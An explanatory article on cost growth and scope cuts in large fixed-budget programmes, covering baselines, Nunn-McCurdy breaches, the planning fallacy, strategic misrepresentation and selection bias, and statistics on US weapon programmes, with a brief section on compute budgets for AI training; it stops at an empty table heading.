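# Cost growth and scope cuts in large AI programmes with fixed budgets

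## What cost growth and scope cuts are and how they are measured

Cost growth is the rise of a programme's actual cost above the estimate that its sponsors approved. Most large technical programmes have some, whether they build fighter aircraft, rockets, tunnels or computer systems. When sponsors cannot or will not add money, the programme instead finishes late, buys fewer units than planned, or leaves out a function or a test. A scope cut, which engineers also call descoping, is the dropping or weakening of something the programme had promised. Studies of cost growth have to cover scope cuts too, because a programme that cuts enough of its scope can report that it stayed within budget.

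Researchers at RAND, an American research institute that works for the US military, were comparing the estimated and actual costs of weapons by the late 1950s. Government auditors and transport economists have since made many such comparisons, but these do not all measure cost growth in the same way. To interpret a figure such as "40 percent over", a reader needs to know which estimate it is measured against, what prices it uses and how many units it covers.

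### The baseline and its date

A baseline is the approved estimate of cost, schedule and performance against which people later judge a programme. US law requires the Department of Defense to draw one up for every major defence programme when the programme officially starts (Congressional Research Service, *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*). NASA sets a similar baseline for every project with a life-cycle cost of $250 million or more. Cost growth is the ratio of a later cost figure to the baseline. In *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2007) divide the cost in a programme's final report to Congress by the baseline from an earlier milestone, so 1.4 means 40 percent over the baseline.

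The date of the baseline can determine whether projects appear to finish over or under budget. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) compares the final costs of 78 Dutch roads, railways, bridges and tunnels with the estimates at the formal decision to build. The projects finished 16.5 percent over on average. Costs rose by an average of 19.7 percent between that decision and the start of construction, then came in 4.5 percent under during construction. A baseline set at the start of construction would therefore have shown an average underrun.

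Measuring cost growth from the formal decision can still understate it, because sponsors sometimes commit earlier, when estimates are usually lower. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls this earlier commitment the "real decision to build".

Managers tend to want cost growth measured from a later date. The management of the Great Belt link, a sea crossing within Denmark, and the Øresund link, between Denmark and Sweden, objected to the overruns that *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) gave for them. It wanted the baseline to be a budget drawn up after politicians had approved design changes, some of them for environmental reasons, and after the project companies had taken charge. *Megaprojects and Risk* kept the estimate from the decision to build, because that was the information the decision-makers had. The managers' baseline would be fairer for judging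 the managers, but it cannot show whether the people who approved the crossings knew what they were likely to cost.

Cost ratios can vary widely within a single weapon programme, depending on which early estimate is used as the divisor. *System Acquisition Strategies* (Perry, Smith and colleagues, 1971), a RAND study for the US Air Force, lists four ratios for the F-111 combat aircraft, from 1.41 to 2.07.

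Sponsors can also replace the baseline partway through a programme and then measure cost growth from the new figure. The Nunn-McCurdy Act, a US law of 1982, requires the Department of Defense to tell Congress when a major programme's unit cost (development, production and any construction costs, divided by the number of units bought) rises too far. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the thresholds as 15 percent over the current baseline or 30 percent over the original one for a "significant" breach, and 25 or 50 percent for a "critical" breach. Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in its defence act for fiscal year 2006, so that the department could no longer avoid a breach just by approving a new baseline. At first, the department could still avoid some breaches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline*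 reported that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone were both more than 50 percent above their original baselines but did not count as breaches, because a further rule change allowed the department to raise the original baseline to the current one.

Correcting for inflation and quantity matters as much as the date. Cantarelli and colleagues consider mixing nominal and inflation-adjusted prices the main reason why published averages differ so much. When a programme buys more or fewer units than planned, Perry and colleagues recalculate the original estimate for the number built and divide the actual cost by this adjusted estimate, because otherwise the ratio would compare the costs of different quantities.

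Even a corrected ratio does not by itself show how well a programme was managed. Perry and colleagues imagine a simple programme built from off-the-shelf parts with a ratio of 1.2, and a very advanced weapon with a ratio of 1.6. The simple programme's 20 percent growth may reflect bad management, while the weapon's 60 percent may be money well spent.

### Fixed budgets and what gives way

A fixed budget is a spending limit that the programme cannot raise by itself. It can be a total cap, a yearly cap, a fixed-price contract or an allocation of computing.

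A total cap sets one spending limit for the whole job. Congress imposed one on F-22 fighter production in 1997 after a run of cost increases, and by 2003 it stood at $37.5 billion. The law did not say how many aircraft the money had to buy. According to *Tactical Aircraft* (2003), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon in 2001 expected production to cost $43 billion, and its offices disagreed on whether that would buy 297 aircraft or 333. The budget for 2004 proposed moving $876 million from production to development, where costs were also rising, and lowered the plan to 276 aircraft. The expected production cost, $42.2 billion, was still above the cap, and GAO expected the number of aircraft to fall further if Congress enforced it.

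Under a yearly cap, a programme may have enough money in total but be unable to spend it when the work needs it. Sponsors commonly respond with a stretch-out, which spreads the same work over more years. *The Costly Alternative to Controlling Cost*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how this drives costs up again. Contractors do use yearly limits as an excuse, so such claims need checking. Boeing, which builds the main stage of NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) rocket, blamed part of its delay on a funding cut in fiscal year 2015. NASA's inspector general found that Boeing received $53 million less than planned that year, compared with the $150 million cut it had expected, and that the contract later grew by nearly $1 billion.

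Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the supplier agrees to a price and bears any cost above it. Any overrun appears in the supplier's accounts, and the buyer sees it only if the supplier delivers late, delivers something worse or asks to renegotiate. US procurement rules provide for cost-reimbursement contracts when the work is highly uncertain. Under these, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs. The SLS contract with Boeing is of this type, which is one reason its cost growth is visible.

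A fixed allocation of compute limits a programme as a budget cap does, but in chip-hours instead of money. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model, or the hardware that supplies it. Suppose a team has 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If failed runs and restarts use a third of that, 14.4 million remain for the final model. The team spends exactly what it planned, but the model is smaller than planned or has had less training.

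In all of these cases, a programme can miss its targets for cost, schedule, quantity or performance. Williamson, in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*, treats changes in cost, schedule and quantity as interrelated, and notes a strong chance that the US military will end up with fewer units of a weapon than it first contracted for. Where sponsors can find more money, they usually let cost rise first. Perry and colleagues found this pattern in American weapons of the 1960s, which on average met their performance goals, slipped somewhat in schedule and overran more in cost. They inferred that the Pentagon had accepted higher costs to get the performance it wanted. Sponsors with a fixed budget cannot do this, so they have to accept delays, fewer units or lower performance instead.

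### A worked example

A programme with a fixed budget of $28 billion might plan to spend $8 billion on development and then buy 20 units at $1 billion each. If development costs $12 billion instead and the sponsor holds the total at $28 billion, $16 billion remains for production, enough for 16 units.

| Billions of dollars, except units | Plan | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 8 | 12 | +50% |
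| Units bought | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| Total spending | 28 | 28 | 0% |
| Total for 16 units | 24 | 28 | +17% |
| Unit cost | 1.40 | 1.75 | +25% |

A spokesman for this programme could truthfully say that it did not overrun. A RAND analyst correcting for quantity would compare its cost with what the original plan implied for 16 units ($8 billion plus $16 billion, or $24 billion) and report growth of 17 percent. Building all 20 units would now cost $32 billion, 14 percent over the original plan. Unit cost rose by 25 percent, the largest of these figures, because it combines the 17 percent growth with the effect of spreading the planned $8 billion of development over 16 units instead of 20, which on its own raises the cost of each by about 7 percent.

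That last effect can occur without cost growth. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon once cut its order for the Small Diameter Bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 after revising how many it expected to use. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, yet unit cost in the legal sense rose 17 percent, enough for a significant breach. Because unit cost can overstate growth when a buyer simply wants fewer units, Congress created an exception that lets a programme avoid one penalty for a critical breach, the loss of its earlier approval to proceed. The exception applies only if, with the change in quantity set aside, unit cost has risen by no more than 5 percent over the current baseline or 10 percent over the original, and if rising costs were not the reason for the cut. The $28 billion programme would have a critical breach despite spending no more than planned, and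 it would meet neither condition for the exception. At 20 units its unit cost would have been $1.6 billion, 14 percent over, and it made the cut entirely because of rising costs.

Perry and colleagues observed that American weapon programmes of the 1960s typically exceeded their projected total funding "only modestly", because the services often bought fewer units when costs rose. The totals therefore make those programmes look much better than they were. Where budgets are fixed, total spending understates cost growth, so a reader also has to check what the money bought.

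Official reports sometimes omit scope cuts. After the 2003 review, GAO found that the Pentagon's two latest reports to Congress on the F-22 gave only the number of aircraft the Air Force could buy by exceeding the production cap by $5.4 billion, not the smaller number the cap would allow.

NASA's accounting for the SLS rocket hid cost growth by moving work to later flights instead of cancelling it. In its December 2017 replan, NASA decided that about $782 million of the estimate for the first flight belonged to later flights and removed it, but left the baseline of roughly $7 billion unchanged. By NASA's calculation, the development cost had then grown by 14.7 percent. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2019) also removed the $782 million from the baseline and calculated growth of 29.0 percent. Growth above 30 percent would have required a new baseline and fresh authorisation from Congress.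 NASA officials argued that the costs did belong to later flights, which may be right, but accepted that leaving the baseline unchanged could understate the growth. NASA had also set no baseline for anything after the first flight, so nobody could track the costs once they had moved.

GAO could correct the SLS figure because the work that was moved had a known cost. Cuts to performance are harder to detect. Suppose the sponsor of the $28 billion programme insists on all 20 units, and the engineers cover the $4 billion development overrun by leaving out a sensor, which lowers the production cost of each unit to $0.8 billion. Total spending is still $28 billion and unit cost, including development, is still $1.4 billion. Only the 50 percent overrun on development shows up in the figures.

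The only remedy is to measure performance directly. Perry and colleagues asked the officers in charge of each project to pick four or five crucial performance figures, such as a missile's range, and compared what the programme had promised with what it delivered. This method catches a shortfall in range but would probably miss a cancelled test, which doesn't change any of the chosen figures until something fails.

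### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of finished, similar projects whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict the cost of a new one, instead of adding up the costs of its parts. If comparable tunnels ended on average at 1.3 times their estimates, a new tunnel with an estimate of $1 billion will probably cost about $1.3 billion. Perry and colleagues proposed a version of this for weapons, in which analysts would rate a new system's technical difficulty and predict its cost growth from past programmes of similar difficulty and length. They warned that the prediction holds only if sponsors run the new programme much as they ran the old ones. The method's weak point is choosing the class. The worst overrun among the Dutch projects, 164 percent, was on the Tweede Heinenoordtunnel, the first bored tunnel in the Netherlands. A forecaster who put it in a class with ordinary Dutch roads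 and bridges would have had no warning of such a large overrun.

The method is hard to apply to frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable when released. Developers commit large sums to chips and data centres before they know what the resulting model will be able to do, and forecasters attach dates to capability targets, the levels of ability they expect AI systems to reach. Weapons and space programmes made similar early promises, which is why people who plan around AI dates want to know how far to discount those dates. The comparison is imperfect because a training run takes months while a fighter aircraft takes a decade or more, and a successful company may be able to raise its own budget. Developers also seldom publish a baseline, so outsiders may have no way to tell whether a model is smaller than intended.

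## Why programmes are underestimated and what a spending cap then does

Past cost growth is a guide to a new programme only if both have the same causes of growth, and researchers disagree about the causes. Psychologists think planners honestly misjudge how long their work will take and what it will cost. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, thinks promoters often understate costs on purpose to win approval. Some economists add that a sponsor choosing between uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too low, even if every estimator is honest and unbiased. All of these causes can affect the same programme. If the budget is fixed, the programme then has to make up the shortfall by changing its schedule or cutting its scope.

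### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often been late before. They argued that this happens because planners usually think through the steps of the project at hand and neglect how similar projects turned out. Each possible disturbance, such as a strike or a late delivery, looks unlikely, so the plan leaves it out. But there are many of them, and if ten independent disturbances each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65 percent.

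Planners who know this may add a margin, but it is usually too small because they don't move far enough from the original figure. Psychologists call this anchoring. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, recount a classic experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 percent among those who saw a 10 and 45 percent among those who saw a 65.

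In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in a thesis that was already close to completion. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, leaving out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Students who predicted longer times did take longer, so the guesses were still informative. In a later experiment, the bias vanished when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with their forecast. Without that instruction, students tended to blame earlier delays on one-off outside events, so the delays had little effect on their next predictions.

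Kahneman saw the same kind of underestimate in his own team, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that the members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

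Flyvbjerg doubts that optimism explains much of the underestimation in large public projects. In *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009) he objects that most of the experiments used simple tasks and people who were not professional forecasters, and that a whole profession would not repeat the same mistake for decades. The second objection is weaker where feedback is slow, since someone who estimates the cost of a tunnel may wait ten years for the result and see only a few tunnels in a career. On the first objection, Kahneman and Tversky cite a study of engineers who underestimated how long repairs to power stations would take.

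The planning fallacy would be in doubt if experienced estimators with no stake in approval were right on average. Some evidence of this comes from Sweden. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that 276 road and rail projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost on average only 4 percent more than the estimate at the final go-ahead. By then, though, engineers had surveyed the ground and settled the design, which left much less room for optimism than at the start.

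### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understating of costs, or overstating of benefits, to get a project approved. Promoters compete for limited money, so a low estimate improves their chances, and the sponsor has usually committed to the project by the time the real cost appears. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe this incentive at each level of a typical public project. A local government wants national money and knows more about the project than the officials who decide whether to fund it. Its consultants want to be hired again. Construction firms bid low because they expect to charge heavily for later changes. A planner interviewed in Britain said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to say so, since high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

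The Sydney Opera House is a clear example of a project budgeted too low for political reasons. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, wanted construction under way before an election that his party might lose. He published a low budget and told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the building. The opera house cost 102 million Australian dollars against a first budget of 7 million, even though the design was scaled down.

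Flyvbjerg argues that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learned, but nine in ten of the transport projects in his sample cost more than estimated, and the estimates did not improve over 70 years. He finds more direct support for deliberate underestimation in the difference between railways and roads. Rail projects typically compete with one another for discretionary grants, while road agencies receive a block of money to divide up themselves, and cost growth is about twice as high for rail. In a study of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 234 projects, the stated causes included deliberate slanting for a quarter of the rail projects and none of the road projects. However, road builders also get more practice, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge, so the incentives may not explain the whole gap.

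Large overruns where nobody gains from a low estimate would count against the theory. Private companies spending their own money are an imperfect test, because their managers also compete for capital, but they do badly too. RAND examined 44 chemical plants of new types, owned by firms such as 3M and du Pont, and found that they cost more than twice their initial estimates. Sweden offers a better test. The state Transport Administration plans and builds all the projects in the national investment plan, and its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects, so Eliasson sees no reason for it to understate them. Yet estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between a project's first entry in the plan and the point when it was ready for construction. Towns and industries that want a project do have a reason to understate its cost, and the government sometimes orders the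 agency to include one before anyone has assessed it properly. Deception may therefore explain part of the Swedish growth, but it is hard to blame the agency's own estimators.

### Selecting the lowest estimate

Costs can exceed estimates on average even when estimators are neither optimistic nor dishonest. Sponsors use estimates to decide what to build, so they are more likely to build the projects whose estimates happened to be too low. The economists James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa made this argument about first-of-a-kind projects in *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1986).

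Suppose an agency has four satellite designs, each of which would really cost $100 million. The cost estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, so about two thirds of them fall between $80 million and $120 million. A typical set of four would be close to $79, $94, $106 and $121 million. These average $100 million, so the estimators have made no systematic mistake. The agency picks the design with the lowest estimate, budgets $79 million and ends up paying $100 million, which is cost growth of about 26 percent.

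The lowest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 20 percent, the lowest estimate therefore averages about 0.79 of the true cost (1 − 1.03 × 0.20), which means growth of about 26 percent (1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.26). The same calculation gives 13 percent growth with two designs and 44 percent with ten. With one design there is no selection, so there is no growth on average. Greater uncertainty increases the growth, to 45 percent for four designs with a standard deviation of 30 percent. The example overstates growth because it assumes that all the designs have the same true cost. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* and found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options differ more in true value, because the best option is then chosen more often on merit.

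Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, simulated the effect of selection on cost growth using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the published costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefit to cost. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 percent produced average cost growth of about 15 percent among the selected projects, and errors of 50 percent produced about 30 percent. Published studies of real projects report averages between 0 and 50 percent. Selection could therefore account for overruns of the usual size, but the simulation can't show that it does, because nobody knows how large the errors in the original estimates were.

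Honest estimates would also produce one-sided errors among the projects that sponsors select, which undermines Flyvbjerg's inference from such errors that promoters lie. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that this refutes his argument but not his conclusion, since promoters may still lie. They also show that the selected projects are better on average than a random draw from the candidates, so uncertain estimates are still worth using. However, a stricter approval threshold makes the selected projects' results worse, on average, relative to their estimates.

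Selection cannot explain an overrun where the estimate did not influence the choice of project. It also fits the Swedish figures poorly. If selection were the main cause, a typical project should cost noticeably more than its estimate, but Eliasson found that the most common change between first entry and readiness was close to zero, and that a minority of projects with huge increases pulled up the average. He suggests that early estimates reflect the most likely cost, not the average one. Because a project can go far over its estimate more easily than far under, even an honest estimate of the most likely cost will be too low on average.

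New technology makes all of these problems worse. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) linked estimation errors to poorly defined systems, later scope changes and the amount of innovation. When a design is vague, the estimate depends more on the planner's optimism and on chance, and a dishonest estimate is harder to expose.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute underestimation to both honest error and deception, and consider how good a forecaster's feedback is and whether anyone gains from a wrong forecast. Weather forecasters get quick feedback and have no reason to lie, so their forecasts are close to unbiased. Small entrepreneurs who own their firms have no one to deceive, yet a third of them consider success certain when more than 80 percent fail. The largest errors should occur where feedback is poor and incentives are bad, as with new railways.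 If so, costs should grow more when promoters compete for scarce money. Comparing years when funding is scarce with years when it is plentiful can test this.

Eliasson thinks the exact mix of causes matters less than it seems, because sponsors should reconsider any project whose cost has risen, whatever the reason. The mix does matter for prediction, because a reference-class forecast corrects for all the causes at once only if the projects in the class faced similar competition and pressure.

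### Hirschman's hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman defended low estimates. He argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. If they foresaw the difficulties they would never begin, so their ignorance works as a "hiding hand" that gets worthwhile projects started. He drew his conclusions from eleven development projects, including a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that was meant to use local bamboo. The bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened, and its managers had to find other supplies, which left the mill less dependent on a single source.

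Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in 2016 that planners who overlook costs often overestimate benefits too. In a much larger sample than Hirschman's, they found that it was rare for unexpected benefits to outweigh cost overruns, as he had described, and common for projects to cost more and deliver less than forecast. The railways in Flyvbjerg's data, for example, cost on average 45 percent more than forecast and carried about half the expected passengers.

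Selection could also produce this combination, so it doesn't prove that planners deceived anyone. It still counts against Hirschman's hiding hand argument, which requires unexpected benefits to exceed unexpected costs. His defenders can answer that some worthwhile projects would never have begun under honest estimates, and no sample of completed projects can settle that. But they would also have to count the better projects that never got the money. The hiding hand is especially hard to rely on under a fixed budget, because the sponsor cannot pay for solutions once the difficulties appear.

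### What a spending cap does to an underestimated programme

Suppose a programme has a budget of $2 billion a year for five years, or $10 billion in all. Its managers expect to spend $8 billion on the work itself. The other $2 billion covers a standing cost of $0.4 billion a year for facilities, management and permanent staff, which stays the same however fast the work goes. The work actually needs $12 billion.

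| Choice | Years | Total spending ($ billion) | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on time at the planned total | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Keep all the work under the yearly cap | 7.5 | 15 | 100% |
| Add money and finish on time | 5 | 14 | 100% |

If the programme ends on time, the standing cost takes $2 billion and leaves $8 billion for work, which is two thirds of what the work needs. That may bring much less than two thirds of the benefit if the work is useful only when complete, like a tunnel, rather than in parts, like a fleet of trucks.

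The alternative is to stretch the programme out. After the standing cost, the cap leaves $1.6 billion a year for work, so $12 billion of work takes 7.5 years and the total comes to $15 billion. If the sponsor could provide money when the work needed it, the programme would take five years and cost $14 billion. The extra $1 billion is all standing cost for the additional two and a half years. The programme never exceeds its yearly budget of $2 billion, even though its total cost is 50 percent above the plan.

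The duration of a stretched programme equals the cost of the work divided by the difference between the yearly cap and the yearly standing cost. Duration and total cost therefore rise steeply as the cap approaches the standing cost. If the sponsor lowered the cap by a quarter, to $1.5 billion a year, the programme would take 10.9 years and cost $16.4 billion. If the standing cost were $1 billion a year under the original cap, the programme would take 12 years and cost $24 billion, compared with $17 billion if funding were unconstrained. Real stretch-outs can cost more, because the example ignores inflation and parts that go out of production.

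### Why cuts come late

Managers can finish two thirds of the work only if they know from the first day that they must drop the other third. If they find out later, they finish less, because the money already spent on the dropped parts is lost. The table shows what happens if the team has until then advanced all parts of the $12 billion of work at the same rate, still has to stop after five years, and uses the remaining budget to finish as many parts as it can.

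| When managers cut | Work already done ($ billion) | Money left for work ($ billion) | Share of promised parts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 8.0 | 67% |
| After 2 years | 3.2 | 4.8 | 55% |
| After 3 years | 4.8 | 3.2 | 44% |
| After 4 years | 6.4 | 1.6 | 29% |

After four years every part is 53 percent complete, so dropping one saves only the remaining 47 percent of its cost. The programme spends $10 billion in each case shown, but it delivers less than half as much in the last row as in the first. A team could avoid this loss by finishing one part before starting the next, but the parts of an aircraft or a software system usually have to be developed together.

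Managers still have reasons to delay reporting a shortfall. Some do not yet know how large it is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the first estimate anchors later ones, and managers who see each delay as bad luck will not conclude that the whole plan is underfunded. Others know but gain little by speaking early, when the sponsor could still cancel a programme that the low estimate helped to get approved.

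Outside resistance to cuts also grows with time. Eliasson describes how Swedish towns plan housing around a promised railway, so a cut that would at first have disappointed only a few planners later disrupts many other projects. Voters resent losing something promised more than they welcome an unnamed alternative. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can demand additions because they know that the government seldom cancels. Each addition has supporters, but nobody argues for the project that would otherwise have received the money. Project managers tend to treat the first estimate as an allowance and have little reason to look for a cheaper design while they are below it.

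### Reserves and planned lists of cuts

A cost reserve is money in the budget that managers have not assigned to any task. It delays scope cuts by covering the first unexpected costs. Choosing its size is difficult because the people who set it are usually as optimistic as those who made the estimate. Eurotunnel, the company that owns the Channel tunnel, told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction then ran 80 percent over budget.

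Britain's Department for Transport based its allowances for cost overruns on the actual overruns of finished projects. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, it added 15 percent to the estimate for a road if it would accept an even chance of overrunning, and 32 percent if it would accept only a one in five chance. For a railway, it added 40 percent for an even chance. To discourage cost growth after approval, the department also advised a further risk allowance equal to half of the first addition. A local authority that used this allowance would have to pay at least half of the increase itself, and all of any increase beyond the allowance.

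The $10 billion programme could have used the same method. If its managers had known that work in similar programmes cost 50 percent more than estimated, they could have promised only the parts they expected to cost $5.3 billion and kept $2.7 billion in reserve. Those parts would have cost $8 billion, and the programme would have delivered everything it promised on time. It would have done no more work than the programme that cut a third on the first day, but the sponsor would have known what it was buying. But a rival who promised the full scope for the same $10 billion would have looked better. A generous reserve can also weaken cost discipline. Eliasson suggests this as one possible reason why costs on Italian projects grew during construction even though the authorities had overestimated what they needed.

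Reserves run out, so some programmes also prepare a list of possible scope cuts before they start. A useful list gives the saving from each cut, its effect on performance and the last date on which the saving is still available. Dropping a second instrument might save $600 million before the contract is signed but only $200 million two years later. The managers also agree in advance on a trigger for cuts, such as the reserve falling below a set share of the cost of the remaining work, so that they don't have to argue about it during a crisis. In its competitions for cost-capped science missions, NASA asks each team for a full set of scientific goals and a minimum below which the mission would not be worth flying, and the difference between the two is how much the team can cut.

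A list helps only if someone acts on it before the dates pass. Sweden's planning process lets the government stop a project at three decision points before construction, but Eliasson reports that each revision of the national plan usually drops fewer than a handful of projects, and often none.

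## Statistics on cost, schedule and performance in past programmes

American weapon programmes have the longest statistical record of how far results depart from plans. RAND researchers built the early samples programme by programme. Later analysts could use the Selected Acquisition Reports, in which the Pentagon regularly tells Congress what each major programme has cost and how much more it will need. Researchers have since compiled larger datasets on other kinds of project, such as power stations and computer systems. In nearly all these samples, projects cost more than planned on average. The size of the overrun depends heavily on which projects the researchers included and how they measured it.

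### American weapons from the 1950s to the 2010s

Perry and colleagues collected data on 24 systems of the 1960s, including helicopters, torpedoes, missiles and the C-5A transport aircraft. As a baseline, they looked for the estimate current when the Pentagon approved development. After correcting for inflation and quantity, they found costs had grown by about 40 percent on average and schedules had slipped by about 15 percent. The cost figure covers only the 15 systems for which they listed cost ratios, all of which cost more than estimated.

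Perry and colleagues also reported that a weapon's performance was likely to deviate from its specification by 30 to 40 percent, counting gains as well as shortfalls. They divided results by targets, or targets by results, so that a ratio above 1 always meant worse than promised. A missile that flew half its promised range would score 2.0. The ratios ran from about 0.5 to 2.0 and averaged about 1.0, so gains and shortfalls roughly balanced. This does not mean that users got what they needed, since extra speed in one weapon does not help the crew of another that falls short on range.

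The 1960s programmes looked better than 21 Air Force aircraft and missiles of the 1950s. One of those, the Bomarc anti-aircraft missile, cost about seven times its earliest estimate. However, the older programmes had attempted larger technical advances. Experts rated the advance each system required on a scale from 1 to 20, and the average was 12.2 for the 1950s and 8.9 for the 1960s. Among programmes of similar length and difficulty, the two decades did not differ significantly. Perry and colleagues concluded that the Pentagon had mainly learned to screen out risky programmes, and was not much better at predicting or controlling the ones it approved. They considered the initial cost estimate "very nearly worthless" for programmes that were rated above 12 and ran for more than five years.

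They also studied the causes of cost growth in several large Air Force programmes. About half of it came from changes in objectives after development had begun, usually because the Air Force wanted more from the weapon. Technical problems accounted for about a third and poor estimating for the remaining 15 percent or so. Much of the extra money therefore paid for added scope, which a sponsor with a fixed budget could have refused.

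Dews, Smith and colleagues (1979), in *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness*, made a similar comparison for 32 systems of the 1970s, using the goals set when the Pentagon approved full-scale development. Costs exceeded the goals by an average of 20 percent and a median of 6 percent. Schedules slipped by an average of 13 percent, and performance again averaged 1.0, with a range from 0.5 to 2.1. Dews and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to reforms that David Packard, then deputy secretary of defence, introduced from 1969, such as more testing before major decisions and competition between rival prototypes. Cost growth averaged 16 percent in programmes with substantial hardware competition and 53 percent in those without it, though both groups were small.

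None of these programmes was complete, however. Their expected costs were rising by 5 to 6 percent of the original estimate each year, and the 17 that had passed the approval point more than three years earlier were 34 percent over. Some of the improvement on the 1960s therefore came from measuring younger programmes. Dews and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that costs in the 1960s sample had risen faster, by 7 to 8 percent a year.

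To compare decades more fairly, Younossi and colleagues measured growth in development costs at the same age for every programme, five years after Milestone B, the Pentagon's approval to begin full development. They found no significant difference between the decades since the 1970s, even after allowing for the changing mix of weapons or giving expensive programmes more weight. An earlier RAND study of completed programmes had put average growth in total cost since Milestone B at 46 percent. The improvement that Dews and colleagues reported in 1979 either faded as the programmes aged or did not extend to development costs.

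*Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023) extends the record to 194 programmes that passed Milestone B between the 1970s and the 2010s. Its cost ratios compare total programme costs without correcting for quantity, so they do not match RAND's. It also measures delay as a share of the time a programme actually took, which makes the delay look smaller. For a programme that was planned to take six years and took eight, the delay is 25 percent of the actual time but 33 percent of the planned time. The last column below converts the paper's medians to shares of planned time.

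| Decade of Milestone B | Mean cost ratio | Median cost ratio | Median delay against plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 2.83 | 1.44 | 32% |
| 1980s | 1.54 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 1990s | 1.66 | 1.26 | 27% |
| 2000s | 1.33 | 1.12 | 27% |
| 2010s | 1.14 | 1.02 | 9% |

Delays did not differ significantly between decades, despite the low figure for the 2010s, and there was only weak evidence that typical cost growth had fallen. The standard deviation of the cost ratios did fall, from 3.62 for the 1970s to 0.37 for the 2010s. Jones and colleagues suggest that cost estimating may be improving, but part of the change could again be because the newer programmes have had less time for their costs to grow. Jones and colleagues excluded programmes that were less than five years old and had not yet fielded anything, but programmes in their sample took 8.6 years on average to get from Milestone B to first use.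 Only two of the 25 programmes from the 2010s in the schedule comparison were complete.

### Programmes under way in 2026

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, with a combined expected cost of more than $2.4 trillion. For the 75 major defence programmes among them, it reports an average of just over 12 years from programme start to initial operational capability, when the first units can use and maintain the weapon. The 43 that have reached this point took 11 years on average. Another 17 have not reached it and are expected to take more than 12.

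The average excludes six programmes that have yet to set a new delivery date, most of them because their delays are so long that they need a new baseline. Two programmes formally postponed initial capability by about a year or more. Another eight delayed events that have to come before it, such as operational tests or the decision to start full production, without moving the date for initial capability. The first use of the Columbia class, the Navy's new ballistic missile submarine, is officially six months late, but the programme estimates that the lead boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule. GAO expects further delays, so the 12-year average will probably rise.

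Cost increases are also common, but a few programmes account for most of the total increase. Of 72 major programmes with cost data in 2026, 46 reported an increase over the previous year, 16 a decrease and 10 no change. A year earlier, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) put the combined increase for 30 programmes at $49.3 billion. Sentinel, the Air Force's planned replacement for its Minuteman III nuclear missile, accounted for more than $36 billion of this, or 73 percent.

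There were similar cases before Sentinel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35, Space Programs Drive Air Force Programs’ Cost Growth* describes a RAND report in which four programmes made up 95 percent of the cost growth in all the Air Force's continuing programmes. They were the F-35A fighter, a missile warning satellite system, a communications satellite system and a family of launch rockets. Average cost growth across the whole portfolio would not have been representative of these four or of the rest.

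### Fat tails

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou compared overruns across 23 types of project in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026). Their data cover 11,011 government and company projects in 126 countries, most of them completed in this century. They measured cost overruns by dividing the actual cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, after removing inflation. The table gives a selection of the results.

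| Project type | Projects | Mean cost ratio | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
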